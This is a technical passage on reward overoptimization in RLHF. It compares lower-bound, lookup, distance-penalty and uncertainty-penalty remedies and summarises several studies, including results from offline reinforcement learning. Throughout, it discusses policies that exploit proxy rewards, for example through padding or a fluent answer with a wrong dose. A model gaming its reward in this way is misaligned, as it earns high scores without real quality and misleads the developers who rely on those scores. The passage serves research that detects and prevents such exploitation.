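The most cautious repair scores each response by the lowest true reward it could have. Suppose that the true reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the embedding space. If a response is at distance $d_i$ from a stored case with true reward $r_i$, its own true reward differs from $r_i$ by at most $L d_i$, so it is at least $r_i-L d_i$. Every stored case gives a minimum of this kind. They all hold at once, so the highest one holds too:

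$$R(z)\ \ge\ m(z)=\max_i\,(r_i-L\,d_i).$$

The same assumptions can't support a higher minimum, because the true reward could be exactly $m$. The function $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and equals the label at every stored case.

With $L=0.3$, the case at $z=2$ guarantees a response at $z=6$ at least $0.8-0.3\times4=-0.4$. The other two cases guarantee only −1.0 and −1.6, so the bound is −0.4, which is the true value. The repairs compare as follows, with the settings used above:

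| $z$ | True reward | Plain lookup, $k=1$ | Abstention beyond 1 | Shrinkage | Gaussian process | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| True reward after strong selection | | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bound is exact here because the true reward always changes at the maximum rate and peaks at a stored case. If the true reward had kept rising with more detail, it would be 2.0 at $z=6$, but the bound would still be −0.4.

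The maximum of the bound always lies at a stored case. Let $b$ be the case with the highest label. At any point, $m(z)$ equals $r_j-L d_j$ for some case $j$, which is at most $r_j$ and therefore at most $r_b$. At case $b$ the distance is zero, so the bound there is at least $r_b$. The highest possible score is therefore $r_b$, and a response reaches it only if it has the same embedding as a stored case with that label, so full caution under unlimited pressure amounts to copying the best recorded response.

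With a new prompt, the policy usually can't copy a recorded case exactly, because the prompt is part of the embedding. The bound then depends on both a case's label and its distance from the new answer. With $L=1$, a case labelled 0.9 at a distance of 0.4 guarantees a score of at least 0.5, while a case labelled 0.7 at a distance of 0.1 guarantees at least 0.6. So the bound can still rank new answers, but it never scores one above the best answer in the record.

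The true reward can fall while the bound rises. For example, a policy might replace a response whose true reward is 0.9 and bound is 0.3 with one whose true reward is 0.6 and bound is 0.5. But as long as the assumptions hold, the true reward can't fall below the bound, so a policy that scores 0.8 has a true reward of at least 0.8. Plain lookup and an unrestrained reward model give no such guarantee.

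### How the guarantee fails

A developer has to guess $L$, because the stored cases only give a minimum for it, the steepest slope between any two of them. The embeddings of the instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug were about 0.28 apart. If a rater would score those two instructions 0.8 apart, $L$ must be at least 2.8. The score guaranteed by a nearby perfect case then falls to zero at a distance of about 0.36, or a cosine of 0.94. Some harmless rewordings in Frias's test had cosines as low as 0.87, so they would lose all their credit.

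Noisy labels cause a different problem, because the formula takes a maximum and so favours labels that are too high. If a response worth 0.4 won its only comparison, the bound starts at 1 there and is 0.6 too high, and it can be too high at nearby points as well. The standard remedy is to subtract a margin from each label. For $N$ cases with $n$ independent comparisons each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

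$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

that covers every case at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 1,000 cases, one comparison each and $\alpha=0.05$, the margin is 2.2, more than twice the whole scale. To get it down to 0.2, a rater with 1,000 choices could afford only about 25 cases, with around 80 comparisons each.

Distance limits also can't protect against errors in $\delta$, the part of the true reward that the embedding leaves out. If an answer differs from the winning answer only in giving a wrong dose, and the embedding is the same for both, the distance between them is zero and all four repairs miss the error.

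### Restraining a learned reward model

None of this requires a lookup score. Suppose that a reward model matches the true reward at every stored case and that its score changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest case, then

$$R(z)\ \ge\ r_\theta(z)-(L+S)\,d.$$

Compared with that case, the reward model's score can be at most $S d$ higher, and the true reward at most $L d$ lower. The linear fit on the detail scale has $S=0.3$, so at $z=6$ its restrained score is $2.0-0.6\times4=-0.4$, the same as the lower bound. A smaller penalty gives no guarantee but may still work. Here, any rate above 0.3 makes the score fall as $z$ rises above 2, which keeps the policy at the best case. Real reward models don't match every label, and $S$ is hard to calculate for a large network.

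*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses for their distance from the starting policy's responses in a reward model's feature space. Distance counts more in directions where the starting policy's responses vary little. If their spread is 0.1 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a distance of 0.5 counts as 5 in the first and 1 in the second. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which helps only if the rater judged responses from the same region.

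Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a form of abstention that works token by token. Their reward model also predicts the next token, and they trained it to imitate the responses in the preference data. If the policy writes a token that this predictor considers impossible in that position, the token gets the lowest possible value. Other tokens keep their usual value. (A neural network rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a small cutoff.)

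They first checked whether unsupported tokens were a useful warning sign by comparing responses from the policy during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the drop may come from other changes in the policy's writing.

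For the main test, a gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 comparisons, and reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters were trained on them. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Dai and colleagues compared their token rule with ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward and two ways of combining four reward models. Most of these alternatives overoptimized. With the token rule, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score at all three sizes and ended highest.

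The rule also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where a plain KL penalty failed. This is good evidence that distance from the data matters more than distance from the starting policy. But 30,000 consistent labels are very different from a few hundred choices by one person. Dai and colleagues also warn that a new prompt may have no supported responses.

Subtracting uncertainty has helped learned reward models too. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to output a mean and a spread for each response's reward. They measured uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlapped with those of other responses, and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward during reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then declined with a standard Bradley-Terry model, but it improved for longer and peaked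 higher with the penalty.

The choice of uncertainty measure seems to matter a lot. The same researchers tested reward models on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. Their model was more uncertain on this material than on ordinary chat, but an ensemble of five standard reward models was roughly as uncertain on both. Subtracting the ensemble's disagreement would therefore hardly discourage a policy from producing unfamiliar responses. The distance to the nearest stored case at least grows as a response's embedding moves away from the stored cases, whether or not the reward models agree.

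### What simulated robots show about distance limits

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from a fixed record of actions and their results, without trying new actions. Researchers in this field have struggled for years with policies that exploit wrong estimates for actions missing from the record. Many of their tests use the same set of simulated walking and maze tasks, where an action consists of at most eight numbers.

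In *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ran, Li and colleagues (2023) pair each situation with the action the policy proposes, find the nearest neighbour among the recorded pairs, and penalize the distance to it. A weight sets how much differences between situations count towards that distance. The method did best on 13 of 18 tasks, against nine alternatives.

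The weight controls how freely the policy can borrow actions from other situations, much as a lookup score can borrow from other prompts. In one test, the policy had to walk right along a line. At every second position the record contained only steps to the left, and at the others 99% of the steps went left. The policy learned to walk right everywhere by borrowing the few rightward steps from neighbouring positions, which two rival methods failed to do. On a standard walking task, performance suffered when Ran and colleagues set the weight very low, so that differences between situations hardly counted. Performance also suffered at a very high weight, because that ruled out most borrowing.

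When the team pulled the policy towards the average action of the two or four nearest pairs instead of the single nearest, performance improved on almost none of the tasks and training became much less stable. They suspect that some of the neighbours' actions were poor. This isn't direct evidence against a larger $k$ in lookup, where the score averages labels and a poor neighbour lowers it. But it does suggest using the nearest case to measure distance, even if the score averages over several.

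A strict distance limit can also discard accurate scores from a learned model. In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate future rewards in a simple task where an agent walks along a line. The errors were small inside or near the *convex hull* of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the recorded points, and larger far outside it. For very wide networks, they prove that the estimates at a new point and at the nearest recorded point, a distance $d$ away, differ by at most roughly a constant times $\sqrt d+2d$.

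They then removed the data for two small areas on the route through a maze. Three leading methods got much worse, while theirs, which limits distance but allows the policy into gaps, stayed competitive. On the six complete maze tasks, it scored 403 in total, compared with 389 for the best alternative, a small lead given the variation between runs. Setting its distance limit too tight hurt performance, and looser limits did fairly well.

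*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends the trusted region to a band around the hull. Within the band, the network's estimate for an unrecorded action is trained towards its estimate for a neighbouring recorded one, so a kind of lookup corrects the learned function. The paper proves that the estimates in this region are bounded and change smoothly, but they can still be inaccurate. The band can be as wide as the hull, so on the detail scale, where the hull runs from 0 to 2, it could reach $z=4$. There the linear fit gives 1.4 and the true reward is 0.2. The correction would presumably reduce that error, since the neighbouring case has a label of 0.8.

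The convex hull is much less useful for text embeddings. With 1,000 stored cases, the hull has at most 999 dimensions, so if embeddings fill a space with 1,000 dimensions or more, it has no volume and practically every new response lies outside it. Text probably varies in far fewer directions, but a modest number of stored cases would still leave most new responses outside the hull. For one rater, it is more practical to require that a response be close to a stored case than that it lie inside the hull.

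Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a condition. Some methods consider only recorded actions, which avoids extrapolation but prevents the policy from finding anything better. Mao and colleagues also allow actions within a radius of a recorded one. The radius is smaller around actions that worked well and larger around those that worked badly, where the policy has more to gain from looking further.

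| Tasks | Neighbourhood limit | Recorded actions only (IQL) | Limit based on estimated probability (SPOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 walking tasks, total score | 1,194.5 | 1,033.1 | 1,139.9 |
| 6 maze tasks, total score | 441.6 | 392.4 | 359.6 |

As the radius grew, performance first rose and then fell, and with a very large radius the estimated rewards sometimes grew without bound. The method's lead over the others widened when the researchers discarded part of the maze data, which is encouraging for small datasets. On the 18 tasks that both groups used, the earlier nearest-neighbour method of Ran and colleagues did about equally well, scoring 1,325 in total to the newer method's 1,317.

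So allowing a policy to move somewhat beyond the recorded cases seems better than forbidding it, at least in these tasks. For a lookup score, this suggests a smaller deduction than the lower bound requires, perhaps with a tight distance limit around the cases with the highest labels. The limit matters less around cases with low labels because optimization puts little pressure on a policy to approach them.

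### Closer to the data but less certain

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, found that staying close to the data can come with more exploitation. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on recorded preferences, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models, and used accuracy on grade-school maths problems as the true reward. They measured distance by comparing each response's representation in one of the reward models with the average representation of a sample of its training data.

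| Strength of the first penalty | Cosine distance from the average | Disagreement between reward models | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most cautious version produced the responses closest to the average, but the reward models' scores for those responses differed most from one another. Its exploitation, meaning the total amount by which the proxy score's relative growth exceeded the true reward's, was almost five times that of the least cautious version.

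These results are fairly weak evidence, partly because they cover only three settings and one family of models. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution made the responses less varied, but their measure of variety was almost the same for all three versions. The exploitation measure also gives strange results. For the least cautious version, the gap between proxy and true reward fell to about minus 3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy at or near zero. The total also ignores negative gaps.

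The distance measure may explain part of the puzzle, because a response can be close to the average of the data but far from every individual case. If half the cases lie at −1 and half at 1, the average is 0, where there are no cases. A lookup system should therefore measure the distance to the nearest stored case. Even then, reward models can score a familiar kind of response differently if the labels are noisy.

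### What coverage costs

Every distance limit works better when stored cases are close to the responses the policy might write. Mao and colleagues prove that the number of random samples needed to cover a $D$-dimensional region with neighbourhoods of radius $\epsilon$ grows as $(\epsilon/2)^{-D}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the radius therefore takes about $2^D$ times as many cases, or 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

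Suppose every point in a ten-dimensional region is within 0.4 of one of 1,000 cases. Reducing that distance to 0.2 would take about a million cases, and 0.1 about a billion, so one rater can't cover a space like this evenly. With $L=1$, going from 1,000 cases to a million only reduces the largest deduction in the lower bound from 0.4 to 0.2.

The rater doesn't need to cover all of it, though. Regions the policy never reaches need no cases, and low-scoring regions need few, because optimization moves the policy away from them. It is more efficient to train the policy for a while, ask the rater about its highest-scoring responses, and store the answers. The record is then no longer fixed, and the rater's effort goes where a wrong score would do the most damage.

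### Adding a case or retraining

When the rater finds an exploit, a developer can store its embedding with a low label. With $k=1$, the correction applies immediately to every response closer to the new case than to any other stored case. The score needs no retraining, but the policy does, because it still tends to produce the exploits the old score rewarded.

Each stored case changes the score less when the score uses more neighbours. If an exploit had five winning neighbours with equal weights, storing the exploit once as a loss would replace one of them and lower the score from 1 to 0.8. The developer would need three losing cases nearby to bring it below 0.5. Judging a few variations of the exploit is better than storing the same one several times, because the variations cover more of the surrounding space. Even so, the policy may find a similar exploit just outside the corrected region.

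One weakness of the lower bound is that adding a bad case can never lower it, because it takes the maximum over all cases. Suppose an exploit worth 0.1 lies at a distance of 0.1 from a case labelled 0.9. Labelling the exploit shows that $L$ must be at least 8, so the developer has to raise $L$ everywhere. A case labelled 0.9 then guarantees nothing beyond a distance of about 0.11. The developer could instead lower the score only around the exploit, but would lose the guarantee.

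Retraining a reward model is slower and less predictable. One new comparison among thousands may barely change the exploit's score, and giving it extra weight can shift the scores of unrelated responses. In the detail example, adding a fourth case at $z=4$ tilted the whole linear fit and moved the policy to the worst of the original three cases.

But retraining can generalize beyond the examples it uses. If the exploit is padding, a few dozen comparisons between padded and concise answers might teach a reward model to penalize padding on every topic. A lookup score would probably need examples for each topic, because sentence encoders group texts mostly by subject. Adding stored cases therefore suits isolated exploits better than those with a common pattern, for which retraining is the better fit.

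A developer can combine the two methods by keeping the reward model and storing only the exploits. A response within a set distance of a stored exploit gets a low score, and the reward model scores everything else. The reward model doesn't need retraining for each new exploit, but the combination depends on the encoder as much as any lookup score does. If a stored exploit is a fluent answer with the wrong dose, a correct answer in nearly the same words will also get a low score.
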